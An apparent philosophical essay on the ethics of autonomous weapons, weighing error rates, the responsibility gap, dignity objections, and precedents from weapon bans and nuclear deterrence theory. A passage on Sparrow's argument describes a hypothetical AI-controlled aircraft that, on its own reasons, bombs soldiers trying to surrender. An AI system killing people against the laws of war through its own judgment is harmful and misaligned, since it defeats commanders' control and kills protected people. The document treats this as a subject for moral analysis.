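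An absolutist who believes that nobody may ever let a machine determine who dies would reject the machines at both 1,000 and 2,000 attacks. But at 1,000 attacks, rejecting them means accepting 20 more wrongful strikes. Someone who refuses to torture a prisoner to find a bomb can say that the bomber is responsible for the people it kills. That common defence of absolute rules doesn't help her much here, because the army's own crews would carry out the additional wrongful strikes. Her better reply is that the army has other options, such as training the crews for longer or attacking less often.

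Other people believe in moral rules that may be broken when keeping them would do enough harm, a view philosophers call threshold deontology. Most of us think it is wrong to break a promise but would break one to save a life. Suppose someone thinks armies should not let machines select human targets unless this would prevent at least 100 wrongful strikes, and that 5% of attacks by human crews are wrongful, compared with 3% by machines. In a war with 1,000 attacks, using machines would prevent 20 wrongful strikes, so the rule still applies. In a war with 5,000 attacks, it would prevent 100, so the rule no longer applies.

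It may seem odd that a bigger war makes the same drone, with the same error rate, acceptable. Someone who believes in thresholds could avoid this by looking at the rate instead of the total, but would then have to explain why an improvement of 2 in 100 is or isn't enough. If the army would replace 1,000 attacks by crews with 2,000 by machines, the threshold doesn't matter, because switching would prevent no harm.

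A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, would choose the machines for 1,000 attacks. If the machines would make 2,000 attacks, she would prefer the crews on these figures alone, but she would also want to know whether the extra attacks might end the war sooner and whether cheap weapons might make the next war more likely. She would not count the machines' role in choosing the victims as a further wrong to be outweighed. The Americans in the drone experiment who chose the more accurate machine could be consequentialists or believers in thresholds.

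Sparrow thinks it may be a mistake to compare machines with ordinary soldiers. If a soldier carelessly kills two civilians for every ten combatants, it is no excuse that other soldiers kill three. Sparrow suggests that the right standard is perfection, because we can reasonably expect soldiers to obey the rules even if they seldom do so perfectly. He seems right about what excuses a soldier, but a commander deciding whether to send crews or machines isn't excusing anyone's mistakes. She can predict that both will make some, and she can guarantee that there are none only by calling off the attack.

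### Who is responsible?

Sparrow's most influential argument doesn't depend on how often machines make mistakes. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers. They have laid down their weapons and made it clear that they want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the machine had reasons for what it did, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime. Sparrow considers who could fairly be blamed instead:

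- The programmer may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong people, in which case the army accepted the risk. If the machine learns from experience, she also can't predict or control what it does, just as parents can't control their children once they have grown up and left home.
- The commander would normally answer for a weapon that went astray, as officers do for stray shells. But if the machine really chose its own target, it seems unfair to punish her for a choice she didn't make.
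- The machine can be blamed only if it makes sense to punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires the capacity to suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy. A machine that could suffer like that would be a person, and there would be no moral gain in sending it to die in place of a soldier.

Sparrow believes that someone must be answerable for every death in war. This is the least that respect for an enemy requires, and the dead person's family is entitled to know who killed him and why. If his argument is right, an army that uses autonomous weapons must either leave nobody answerable for some killings or punish officers unfairly. He concludes that armies should not use them.

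Sparrow's argument applies only to future machines that act on something like their own aims but don't understand morality well enough to be blamed. He compares them to child soldiers. Neither the Harpy nor a drone that matches the corporal to a target profile is such a machine. Sparrow says that existing autonomous weapons are similar to other long-range weapons that may go astray, so their commanders can answer for them. Making these weapons more sophisticated would create the responsibility gap, so engineers could avoid it by keeping them simple.

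Hammes gives the usual military answer that commanders are responsible for their forces and operators for their weapons, and that a person has to activate every autonomous weapon. This may be enough for the law. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be liable for her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to act. A drone can't commit a crime, so the doctrine doesn't fit perfectly, but governments could require a named officer to answer for every launch. But Sparrow worries that blaming this officer might be unfair, which it could be even if the law required it.

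Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a senior enough person could volunteer in advance to take the blame. They call this "blank check" responsibility. Punishing the volunteer would be less unfair because he would have agreed to it. But agreeing to take the blame for something doesn't make a person guilty of it. A man who volunteers to serve his brother's prison sentence for robbery may be generous, but he didn't commit the robbery. The volunteer could apologise to the families, pay compensation and resign, but he might not be able to tell them why their relatives died.

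A stronger reply is that the commander may be to blame for launching the weapon at all. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject Sparrow's conclusion about child soldiers. They say that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for the killings by children whom the rebel group abducted and armed. Kony wanted the killings, but well-meaning people can be responsible too. Someone who lets a learner driver take a car out alone is negligent and must answer for what happens.

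This also helps with a related objection by Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*. He objects that people remain responsible for what autonomous weapons do, so they must take the blame for actions they could neither control nor reasonably predict. But if a commander knows she can't predict what a weapon will do in a crowded town, she has a good reason not to launch it there. If she launches it anyway, she can fairly be blamed for taking the risk. Wood and Rebera think a commander with good judgement and some basic knowledge of an opaque system can still use it responsibly. For example, she might not know why the software confuses certain vehicles, but she could know enough to keep the weapon away from a road full of refugees.

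### Risks worth taking

Sometimes everyone takes reasonable care and a weapon still kills the wrong person. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame for this, and compare it with the collapse of a bridge. Engineers design a bridge to withstand a certain amount of strain, called its tolerance level. If the bridge collapses under ordinary traffic, somebody has probably done their job badly, but if it collapses in a flood that happens once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because making it strong enough would have used money that could do more good elsewhere.

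They think governments should likewise decide how reliable autonomous weapons must be. An engineer who builds a weapon below the standard is to blame for the resulting deaths, and so is an officer who uses a weapon outside its limits. If a weapon that meets the standard still kills a civilian, perhaps nobody is to blame, although the death is a tragedy and the family may be owed compensation.

Unlike drivers, who choose to use a bridge and benefit from it, civilians in a war zone have no choice about autonomous weapons, which protect somebody else's soldiers. Simpson and Müller therefore set two conditions. The risk of unjust death that civilians face from military operations must be lower with autonomous weapons than with an all-human force, and it must be as low as technology allows. They compare the weapons to a dam that protects a valley from floods. The dam might burst, which is a new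 risk for the villagers, but they are better off if their overall risk of drowning is lower.

Their test concerns the risk from operations as a whole, so a lower error rate per attack isn't enough to pass it. With the invented figures, the machines pass if they make 1,000 attacks, provided that engineers can't make them any safer, and fail if they make 2,000.

Reducing the total number of deaths is also not enough. Simpson and Müller borrow an example in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another nearly eliminates the risk for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million, leaving 11 expected deaths. They think the second policy is objectionable because it makes some people less safe for the benefit of others. An army might do the same if its drones made most of a country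 safer but one district much more dangerous.

Simpson and Müller ask why civilians would not reasonably agree to a lower risk. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow answers a similar argument by saying that such consent is close to coerced. An invader who says "accept our robots or face our soldiers" can't claim that the villagers have agreed to anything. Sparrow is right about an army that has no right to be in the village, since using safer weapons doesn't give it one. But if the army is fighting a just war and will have to fight near the village anyway, the villagers' preference for the safer weapon is a strong reason to use it, whether or not we call it consent.

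Ordinary weapons also cause deaths for which nobody is to blame. A shell with a flaw that no inspection could have found might fall short and kill a family, even though the manufacturer and the gunners were careful. Few people conclude from this that artillery is wrong in itself. Sparrow accepts that such accidents happen, but he objects to weapons whose nature makes it "typically impossible" to hold anyone responsible for the deaths they cause.

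That seems a sensible place to draw the line, but autonomous weapons are not obviously on the wrong side of it. When one kills a civilian, an investigation might often find that somebody had skipped a test, set too large a search area or ignored a warning. Sparrow also thinks that weapons of mass destruction and anti-personnel mines are on the wrong side, because nobody takes responsibility for which particular civilians they kill. If he is right, a responsibility gap may be a serious objection to autonomous weapons, but it doesn't make them different in kind from nuclear weapons.

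### Which objections could engineers and lawmakers remove?

More accurate machines could remove the objection that autonomous weapons hit the wrong people. Even the International Committee for Robot Arms Control considers in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* whether machines might sometimes identify targets as well as people do, or better. But if recognising a badly wounded soldier requires something like human intelligence, weapons that attack people may remain too unreliable for decades, while weapons that attack submarines may already be reliable enough.

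The danger that cheap weapons will lead to more attacks is also contingent, but better sensors alone may not remove it. Even if engineers cut the machines' error rate from 3 in 100 to 1 in 100, the army could still do more harm by making over 5,000 attacks instead of 1,000, because the expected number of errors would rise from 30 to over 50. Only limits on how armies use the weapons would rule this out.

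Some philosophers think even the dignity objection depends on how the weapon performs. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, an autonomous weapon meets a basic standard of respect if it acts as a responsible combatant would. People who think a human must judge whether to kill before anyone dies will not accept this.

The responsibility gap looks more permanent than the worry about accuracy, because Sparrow's argument gets stronger as machines become more independent. But armies could choose not to build machines that independent. The gap also arises only when a killing is wrongful, and a machine that attacked only lawful targets, without excessive harm to civilians, would not commit wrongful killings.

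Sparrow wants somebody to answer for lawful deaths too. In the corporal's case, the commander who launched the drone could answer for his death, because she had a reason for the attack and could explain it to his family.

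## How does the objection compare with the case against nuclear, chemical and other weapons?

When governments have banned weapons, they have usually cited the weapons' effects, such as needlessly severe wounds or the number of civilians killed. People who say that a machine must never decide to kill object instead to how the decision is made. The same small drone could kill a soldier with a pilot steering it or with software choosing the target, and a doctor who examined the body could not tell which.

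### Needless suffering

In 1868 Russia invited other governments to St Petersburg to discuss bullets that exploded on hitting a human body. The resulting *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* says that a state's only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling as many men as possible is enough to do this. It adds that weapons go beyond that aim if they needlessly worsen the suffering of disabled men or make their death inevitable. The signatories therefore promised not to use explosive or inflammable projectiles under 400 grams against one another.

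The case against exploding rifle bullets was that they caused suffering with no military purpose. An ordinary bullet already puts a soldier out of the fight, so an explosion in his body adds only pain and a greater chance of death. Armies kept heavier explosive shells, which also cause terrible wounds, presumably because a shell can destroy a gun or a wall and a rifle bullet can't.

Governments reasoned similarly in 1899, when they renounced bullets that expand or flatten easily inside the body, and again when they considered blinding lasers. According to the ICRC's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, Sweden and Switzerland proposed in 1986 to declare the use of laser weapons against people illegal because it would cause unnecessary suffering. That wording met opposition and failed, and the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent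 blindness.

*New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996), a law article, calls the ban on blinding laser weapons the first time in more than 100 years that governments had banned a particular weapon before armies deployed it widely. The ban is therefore a good precedent for acting before autonomous weapons become common, but a poor one for the objection of principle, because governments were concerned about the damage to soldiers' eyes.

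A drone that kills the corporal instantly does not make him suffer needlessly. The 1868 declaration's objection to weapons that make death inevitable might apply to a drone that explodes against a person's head, but it would apply equally to one with a pilot.

### Indiscriminate effects

A disease can't be aimed at one person the way a rifle can. An infection that starts among soldiers may spread to the nearest town, and then to countries outside the war. Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and the ones that fail to explode may kill a farmer or a child years later. Poison gas is objectionable both because it kills soldiers painfully and because it drifts with the wind. Governments agreed on treaties against biological weapons in 1972, chemical weapons in 1993 and cluster munitions in 2008.

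The cluster munitions treaty treats a degree of autonomy as an improvement. It exempts some munitions that release fewer than ten small bombs if, among other conditions, each bomb can detect and engage a single target. The negotiators wanted to stop the bombs from killing civilians, so they favoured sensors that could steer a bomb towards a target such as a tank.

The treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons also reflects these concerns. Its full title, which the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* repeats, refers to weapons that may be "excessively injurious" or have "indiscriminate effects". An accurate drone with an ordinary warhead does not obviously fit either description. The parties could still agree to ban it for another reason, but the title may help explain why campaigners in Geneva talk so much about unreliable machines.

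### Nuclear weapons in law

In its 1996 advisory opinion *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the International Court of Justice addressed the UN General Assembly's question of whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance.

The judges first looked for a treaty or custom that specifically outlawed nuclear weapons. Governments had usually banned weapons of mass destruction through treaties that named them, such as those on biological and chemical weapons, but they had not agreed on a general ban on nuclear ones. The Court held by eleven votes to three that no comprehensive and universal prohibition existed.

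The court then applied the general laws of war and identified two "cardinal principles". States must never use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets, and they must not cause combatants unnecessary suffering. The judges thought the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with these laws. They therefore held that using them would generally be illegal, but could not say whether this was true in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.

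The judges split seven to seven on this finding, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, settled it with his casting vote. The seven who voted against it disagreed with one another. Three had also voted against the finding that there was no comprehensive prohibition. Another, Judge Guillaume, thought the law could not forbid a state to use nuclear weapons if they were its last means of survival.

The Court noted that nuclear weapons differ from conventional arms in quality as well as quantity, and stressed their destructive capacity, the suffering they cause and the damage they can do to future generations. So there is a respectable legal view that nuclear weapons are different in kind because of their effects, regardless of who gives the order to launch. Autonomous weapons could also be different in kind, but for an unrelated reason.

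Bedjaoui called the nuclear bomb a "blind weapon". An autonomous drone that can distinguish a soldier from a medic is much less blind, yet many people would still object to it. The Court also held that the laws of war apply to future weapons, but a drone that makes such distinctions reliably and kills quickly seems to satisfy both cardinal principles. A critic would need another basis for the objection, such as the Martens Clause, which the judges considered an effective way for the law to keep up with military technology.

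In 2017 a large group of governments adopted the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, declaring that any use of nuclear weapons would break the laws of war. The treaty forbids its members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use them under any circumstances, even in extreme self-defence. By September 2025, 95 states had signed the treaty and 74 had ratified it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*. The treaty binds only the states that join it, and no state with nuclear weapons has done so.

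The governments justified the ban on nuclear weapons mainly by its humanitarian benefits, citing the survivors of past attacks and tests, the effects of radiation on women and girls, and the threat to food supplies, the environment and human survival. Evans argues in *Questioning the Status of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* that the treaty also reflects concerns about the security of states. The preamble mentions the risk that a weapon might detonate through accident or miscalculation, but how a launch might happen is a concern only because of what the explosion would do.

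### Two questions, four cases

Who decides on an attack and what the attack does are separate questions, so there are four combinations. The table gives an example of each and shows which objection applies to it.

| Who decides | Discriminate effects | Indiscriminate effects |
|---|---|---|
| A person | A soldier shoots an enemy combatant with a rifle. Neither objection applies. | A leader orders a nuclear strike on a city. The effects-based objection applies. |
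| A machine | An autonomous drone kills one combatant. The process-based objection applies. | A computer launches nuclear missiles in retaliation. Both objections apply. |

The examples describe uses of weapons because the same weapon can have very different effects. A soldier can fire a rifle into a crowd. A nuclear weapon that sank a warship far out at sea might kill no civilians, so it is hard to say that every use of a nuclear weapon would be indiscriminate.

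Under automatic retaliation, a computer would launch missiles when its sensors indicated an attack, without human approval. People may have chosen the target cities years earlier, but the software determines whether to destroy them. Its role is almost the reverse in a drone strike, where a commander has decided to attack and the software determines who dies.

Stop Killer Robots' *Military and killer robots* supports human control with the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer. On 26 September 1983, his computers showed American nuclear missiles on their way, and he correctly decided that it was a false alarm. This is a strong reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but it is mostly about effects. A system that never raised false alarms would remove that worry, but someone with a process-based objection would still think it wrong to destroy a city without a person deciding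 to do so at that moment.

The ordered strike on a city may seem to belong in the bottom row too, since the leader doesn't choose the particular people who die. A critic of autonomous weapons could reply that the leader has chosen to kill everyone in the city, which leaves nobody to select. The drone's commander has not chosen to kill everyone in her area, so the software selects who dies. But "everyone in this city" is a description, and so is "everyone here with a gun and an enemy uniform". The critic still has to explain why a leader who kills people under the first description has chosen her victims, while a commander who uses the second has not. The table is based on the assumption that this can be explained.

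If so, the table supports a difference in kind. The drone and the ordered nuclear strike are each open to an objection that does not apply to the other. Improving the drone's aim would not move it to the top row, and the people in the city would die however carefully the leader thought before ordering the strike. A consequentialist could accept all this and still say that the difference between the rows doesn't matter morally, and the table cannot prove her wrong.

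The table does not rank the four cases. Suppose both objections are sound, and each makes an attack worse. Then killing the corporal with an autonomous drone is worse than killing him with a rifle, and automatic retaliation against a city is worse than an ordered strike that kills the same number of people there. Each of these comparisons changes only one factor. Comparing the drone with the ordered strike changes both, so we need to know how serious each wrong is. Almost everyone would rightly say that destroying the city is far worse, but they would be relying on the number of dead, which the table does not include.

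Technology ethicist Wendell Wallach similarly separates autonomy from destructive power in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Communications of the ACM). He describes lethal autonomy as a set of features that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and thinks the risk depends largely on the munition. Risk is commonly defined as the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences. Suppose an automatic machine gun and an automatic nuclear missile each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing by mistake in a given year. If the gun would kill 10 people and the missile 100,000, the expected deaths per year are 0.001 for the gun and 10 for the missile. Wallach expects nearly all governments to agree that no machine should be able to launch nuclear weapons. The difference in expected deaths explains why, but it would be the same if humans made the mistakes at the same rate.

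### Evil in themselves?

Wallach also thinks that some autonomous killing is wrong whatever its consequences. In *Terminating the Terminator* (2013), he called machines that pick targets and initiate force *mala in se*, Latin for "evils in themselves". Lawyers contrast *mala in se* with acts that are wrong only because the law forbids them, such as driving on the left in France.

His examples of things already considered evil in themselves are rape and the use of biological weapons, but these seem to be evil for different reasons. Biological weapons are evil because of what they normally do, and an army could use a germ that infected only enemy soldiers and made them sleepy without doing anything nearly as bad. Rape is an appalling violation of the victim even if she has no injuries and never finds out. Accurately killing a combatant with a drone can't be evil in the way that using biological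 weapons is, so it could be evil in itself only if killing him that way wronged him. The arguments about dignity and respect are attempts to show that it does.

Wallach also objects that machines lack discrimination and empathy, cannot judge whether civilian harm is proportionate, and cannot be held responsible. Only the lack of empathy and the lack of responsibility seem likely to remain in a machine that performed perfectly. Either might be a good objection, but both need more defence than he gives them, because an artillery shell also has no empathy and cannot be held responsible.

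He considers the reply that future machines may behave more ethically than soldiers, and dismisses it as speculative. If robots ever became ethical actors who could answer for what they did, he says, people could debate whether they were still machines. This fits a principle he later proposed in Communications of the ACM, that only moral agents should make life-and-death decisions about humans. The principle does not depend on how accurate machines are, because greater accuracy alone would never make a machine a moral agent.

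However, he also allows exceptions. He thinks people would probably accept autonomous weapons that protect refugees, as well as those that shoot down unmanned missiles, even though the weapons protecting refugees might well kill the attackers. Few people who consider rape evil in itself would look for circumstances where an army could use it to protect refugees. If a good enough cause can justify letting a machine kill, doing so may still be a serious wrong, but some benefits could outweigh it.

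None of the bans on explosive bullets, blinding lasers or nuclear weapons rested on how anyone made the decision to kill. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines comes closest, since it covers mines that go off when a person approaches or touches them, but governments agreed to it mainly because the mines were killing and maiming civilians.

The laws of war include other rules about how soldiers may kill. For example, a soldier may not pretend to surrender and then shoot the enemy who comes to capture him, even though he could lawfully have shot the same man from a trench. The rule is practical, because enemies who expected this trick would stop accepting surrenders. But many people would also call the trick treacherous, even if nobody else ever learned of it. The law therefore already forbids some ways of killing people whom soldiers are allowed to kill, though banning a type of weapon on those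 grounds would be new.

A ban of this kind would also be harder to enforce. Wallach points out that blinding lasers were fairly easy to define, and that it was fairly easy to prove somebody had used them. Only a few lines of code or a switch may separate an autonomous weapon from one that waits for approval, and an army could change the setting after an inspection. Perhaps earlier bans focused on effects partly because effects leave evidence. The difficulty of enforcement would be a reason to doubt that a ban would work, but it would not make the killing any less wrong.

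### Cheap swarms and mass killing

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made a different argument for a ban. In 2017 he and the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about palm-sized drones that recognise faces and fire a small explosive charge into the victim's head. A salesman boasts that a $25 million order could kill half a city and that nuclear weapons are obsolete. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder politicians and student activists.

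Russell and three co-authors defended the idea behind the film in a 2018 article, which *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) excerpts. They argued that because autonomous weapons do not need individual supervision, a few people could launch an almost unlimited number of them, making them "potentially scalable weapons of mass destruction". A few technicians with a warehouse might be able to massacre a city with a million autonomous drones, whereas doing so with a million rifles would take roughly a million people willing to fire them. Walsh, Russell and Tegmark, in *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons*, add that the attackers could remain anonymous, which would also make them hard to deter.

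Autonomy is essential to this argument, but only because it lets a few people kill many, much as enriched uranium does. The argument therefore shows a similarity between autonomous and nuclear weapons, not that a single drone wrongs the corporal. It would also fail if the drones remained expensive or if cities could easily stop them.

The murders in the film could happen without software choosing the victims, which is what other critics object to. If an attacker loads a photograph of a particular activist into a drone, a person has chosen the victim and the software only has to find her. An attacker with 10,000 photographs could commit a massacre in which a person had chosen every victim.

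Unlike a nuclear bomb, a swarm might also kill every man of fighting age and spare everyone else, or kill only the members of one ethnic group. These attacks would be precise but still atrocities, because most of the victims would be civilians. Greater accuracy makes this danger worse, so advocates of autonomous weapons can't answer Russell just by promising better sensors.

Campaigners often combine the two arguments. Stop Killer Robots repeats the common description of autonomous weapons as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear weapons. It compares them with landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, whose supporters also promised military benefits. It says autonomous weapons may be cheaper to make than "other weapons of mass destruction", but also that nobody should ever delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. Scientific American's *We Cannot Cede Control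 of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence* reported that Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, told a 2024 conference in Vienna that this was "the 'Oppenheimer moment' of our generation".

These comparisons may help persuade governments to act quickly, but they do little to show that autonomous killing is a distinct wrong. Gunpowder changed war enormously, but hardly anyone thinks that killing a soldier with a gun wrongs him more than killing him with a sword. A campaigner can consistently believe both that swarms could become weapons of mass destruction and that a machine must not choose even one victim. But if she mainly stresses the swarms, governments could reasonably respond by limiting the size of swarms and keeping single, accurate drones. This would also follow precedent, since governments have usually dealt with weapons of mass destruction by treaty.

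Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, accepted that the basic technology existed but called the film "very much science fiction" (CNAS (2017)). Mind Matters (2018) quotes him listing four assumptions he considered questionable at best: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that there would be no effective defence, that governments could not keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could carry out large coordinated attacks. He argued that defenders could jam, hack, net or shoot down small drones, and that even chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He also doubted that a ban would prevent terrorists from building crude versions.

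Russell and his co-authors replied that companies were already mass-producing the Switchblade, a small drone designed to kill people. This shows that governments will buy such weapons in quantity, but not that they would use them to massacre cities. A Switchblade also normally has an operator watching through its camera. Three years after the film, a sceptic replying to the essay *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* noted that nobody seemed to be openly developing drones like those in the film, and concluded that they were probably neither easy to make nor very useful.

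The war in Ukraine has since made that conclusion look premature, though it has not proved Russell right. Both armies have used huge numbers of small explosive drones, mostly flown by human pilots, and have defended themselves with jamming and nets over roads, much as Scharre expected. Jamming would be less useful against autonomous drones. Nets and guns would still work, but protecting every street in a city is much harder than protecting a stretch of road.

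A partial defense would help more against even a very large drone swarm than against a nuclear attack. Shooting down half the drones might save roughly half of the intended victims, but if defenders shot down one of two nuclear missiles aimed at a city, the other would still destroy it.

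## Can nuclear deterrence be defended while autonomous killing is ruled out?

In 2013 Pakistan's government became the first to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. Like the other eight nuclear-armed states, Pakistan relies on nuclear deterrence, the threat of nuclear retaliation to prevent an attack. Its diplomats say that no machine may choose to kill even one soldier, although its armed forces keep missiles that could kill millions of civilians. The United States opposes a ban, and its president alone can order a nuclear attack.

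For most of the nuclear age, people feared above all that a human being might push the button, Jaura (2026) writes in *The Race to Keep War Under Human Control*. Many now fear that the decision to attack will pass to a machine. Someone can have both fears, and can accept nuclear deterrence while rejecting autonomous weapons without outright contradiction. But this position is harder to defend because most defenders of deterrence admit that destroying a city would be a terrible wrong, yet argue that a good enough purpose can justify threatening it. A good enough purpose might then also justify letting a drone choose which soldier to kill.

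### Intending what it would be wrong to do

The political philosopher Michael Walzer reluctantly defended deterrence in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), writing that "we threaten evil in order not to do it." He thought that in a supreme emergency, such as Britain faced when it seemed about to lose to Nazi Germany, a country could override even the rule against killing innocent people. He believed nuclear weapons had made such an emergency permanent. Hendrickson notes in *In Defense of Realism* that Walzer accepted deterrence even though it rested on a threat to destroy millions of noncombatants.

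Most people would say that if an act is wrong, intending to do it is wrong too. The philosopher Gregory Kavka calls this the Wrongful Intentions Principle in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). The principle seems to cover conditional intentions as well. Suppose a man resolves to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again, and the neighbour happens to stay polite. The man is nearly as bad as if he had been insulted and killed him.

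Kavka thinks deterrence may be an exception. He describes a leader who correctly believes four things:

- To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust attack, she probably has to intend to retaliate against innocent people. If she bluffed, the enemy would probably find out.
- If she does intend to retaliate, the attack very probably won't happen.
- The attack and the retaliation would each do an enormous amount of harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the attack or less.
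- If the attack happened anyway, she would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because by then she would only be killing millions of people who had done nothing.

Kavka also assumes that when a disaster involving serious injustice looms, people should do whatever has the best expected results, provided there is at most a small risk that they will end up doing something inherently evil. It follows that the leader should form the intention to retaliate, although retaliating would be wrong. Unlike the murderous neighbour's intention, which makes a killing more likely, the leader's intention makes it very likely that she will never have to retaliate.

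This leads to two further paradoxes. A rational and good leader can't form the intention, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to carry it out, though a vengeful leader could form it easily. So it might be right for the good leader to corrupt herself, perhaps through re-education that left her caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka found this conclusion hard to accept and said he saw no entirely satisfactory way to avoid it.

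David Lewis, replying to Kavka in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, observes that forming the intention could be wrong for independent reasons. It might be too risky or unlikely to work, or there might be a better way to dissuade the enemy.

### Bluffing and risk

Jeff McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, examines the most familiar moral argument against deterrence:

1. It would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways a country has to threaten in order to deter its enemies.
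2. It is wrong to intend, even conditionally, to do what it would be wrong to do.
3. A credible policy of deterrence requires people who have this intention.
4. Therefore, nuclear deterrence is wrong, even if it works and nobody ever fires a weapon.

McMahan argues that a president cannot escape the third premise by bluffing, because she could not run the policy alone. The officers below her must really be willing to fire, since the enemy would soon find out if everyone in the chain of command were bluffing. Voters who support deterrence are therefore authorising somebody to have the intention, even if the president herself is bluffing.

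McMahan opposes deterrence but rejects this argument. If the second premise is an absolute rule, then a successful policy of deterrence is as wrong as a nuclear war, which he finds absurd. If the rule is not absolute, the benefits of peace might outweigh it.

He also thinks the argument condemns the wrong thing. He imagines two countries, Sinceria, whose leaders firmly intend to retaliate, and Incertia, whose leaders have scruples and deliberately avoid deciding whether to. Incertia's enemy senses this and is more likely to attack. To add some figures, suppose Sinceria has a 1% chance of being attacked and would certainly retaliate, while Incertia has a 4% chance and would retaliate half the time. Incertia is then twice as likely to use nuclear weapons, at 2% against 1%, yet the argument about intentions condemns only Sinceria.

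McMahan proposes a different objection, that it is wrong to risk doing something terrible, or to support a policy under which others may do it in one's name. On this view, deterrence is wrong because the weapons might be fired, and how wrong it is depends partly on how likely that is. A government that keeps autonomous weapons in reserve would face the same question about the risk of wrongful killing, even if it had not decided to use them.

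### Why some Catholics rejected deterrence altogether

Germain Grisez (1982), in *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent*, accepts the argument that McMahan rejects. He compares a nuclear power to a terrorist who is ready to blow up himself and others unless he gets what he wants. In Grisez's view, the terrorist is morally a murderer even though he hopes nobody will die.

Grisez developed this view with John Finnis and Joseph Boyle. In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), they concluded that deterrence was unjustifiable. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, they thought the West should disarm even though they expected the Soviet Union to take advantage. They thought no prospect of a good result could justify an intention to kill the innocent, and they did not claim that Soviet domination would be better than nuclear war.

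The American Catholic bishops sought a less drastic answer in 1983. They also held that nobody may intend to kill innocent people as part of a strategy of deterrence. But they did not call for unilateral disarmament, and they gave deterrence a "strictly conditional acceptance" as a step towards progressive disarmament (quoted in Sagan 2023, *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*). McMahan points out that they would never have conditionally accepted burning cities, so they can't have thought deterrence was as wrong as that. Grisez objects that a country can tolerate somebody else's wrongdoing for the sake of peace, but not its own, because it can simply stop doing wrong itself.

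In November 2017 Pope Francis went further than the bishops and condemned the possession of nuclear weapons as well as the threat to use them, citing the risk of accidental detonation. He could reach this conclusion without rejecting the bishops' reasoning, because they had accepted deterrence only as a stage on the way to disarmament, and decades later the nuclear powers still had their arsenals. Francis also condemned autonomous weapons, so he did not face Pakistan's difficulty.

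Grisez's argument can even lead to the reverse of Pakistan's position. He objects to the deterrent because the policy includes an intent to kill innocent people, not because the weapons are nuclear, and he leaves aside the killing of enemy soldiers. An autonomous drone that attacks only soldiers would not violate the rule he relies on, so someone could rule out nuclear deterrence on his grounds and still allow the drone to kill the corporal.

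Some people try to defend deterrence without threatening civilians. Sagan wants the United States to aim its weapons at an enemy's military power and senior leaders, not its population. If that threat were enough to deter an enemy, deterrence might not involve an intention to do wrong, but it may not be enough. Anthony Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence*, asks whether any threat strong enough to deter an aggressor would have to be immoral to carry out. McMahan accepts that a limited strike on a remote military base might be permissible, but thinks even limited threats deter mainly because everyone knows the war might escalate.

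### Is it enough that deterrence only threatens?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, whereas armies buy most weapons expecting to use them if they fight. A government might therefore argue that it may threaten a nuclear attack, even though carrying it out would be wrong, because it hopes never to do so. It could still rule out autonomous killing, since it would be doing wrong routinely if it used autonomous weapons.

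But deterrence involves actions as well as threats. Dworkin argues in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985) that people who intend to do something later commit themselves to certain actions now. Submarine crews, for example, practise launching their missiles. Still, practising a launch is less bad than launching, and the difference between threatening and killing seems morally important.

Autonomous weapons could also deter attack without being used, however, so this does not distinguish them from nuclear weapons. Suppose a small country stores 50,000 autonomous drones and announces that it will launch them against any invading army. The neighbour believes this and never invades. The drones kill nobody, and no machine chooses a victim. If the country could permissibly threaten to burn the neighbour's capital, it is hard to see why it could not threaten to attack the neighbour's soldiers with drones.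 A ban on possessing autonomous weapons would then need an exception for deterrence, and nearly every government says it keeps its weapons to deter attack.

Some states may want automated retaliation without nuclear weapons. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) suggests that a smaller power could build a "cyber dead hand", hypothetical software that would attack an enemy's electricity, fuel and water if the smaller power's leaders were dead or cut off. Like a nuclear state, a government that built one could say that it was only making a threat.

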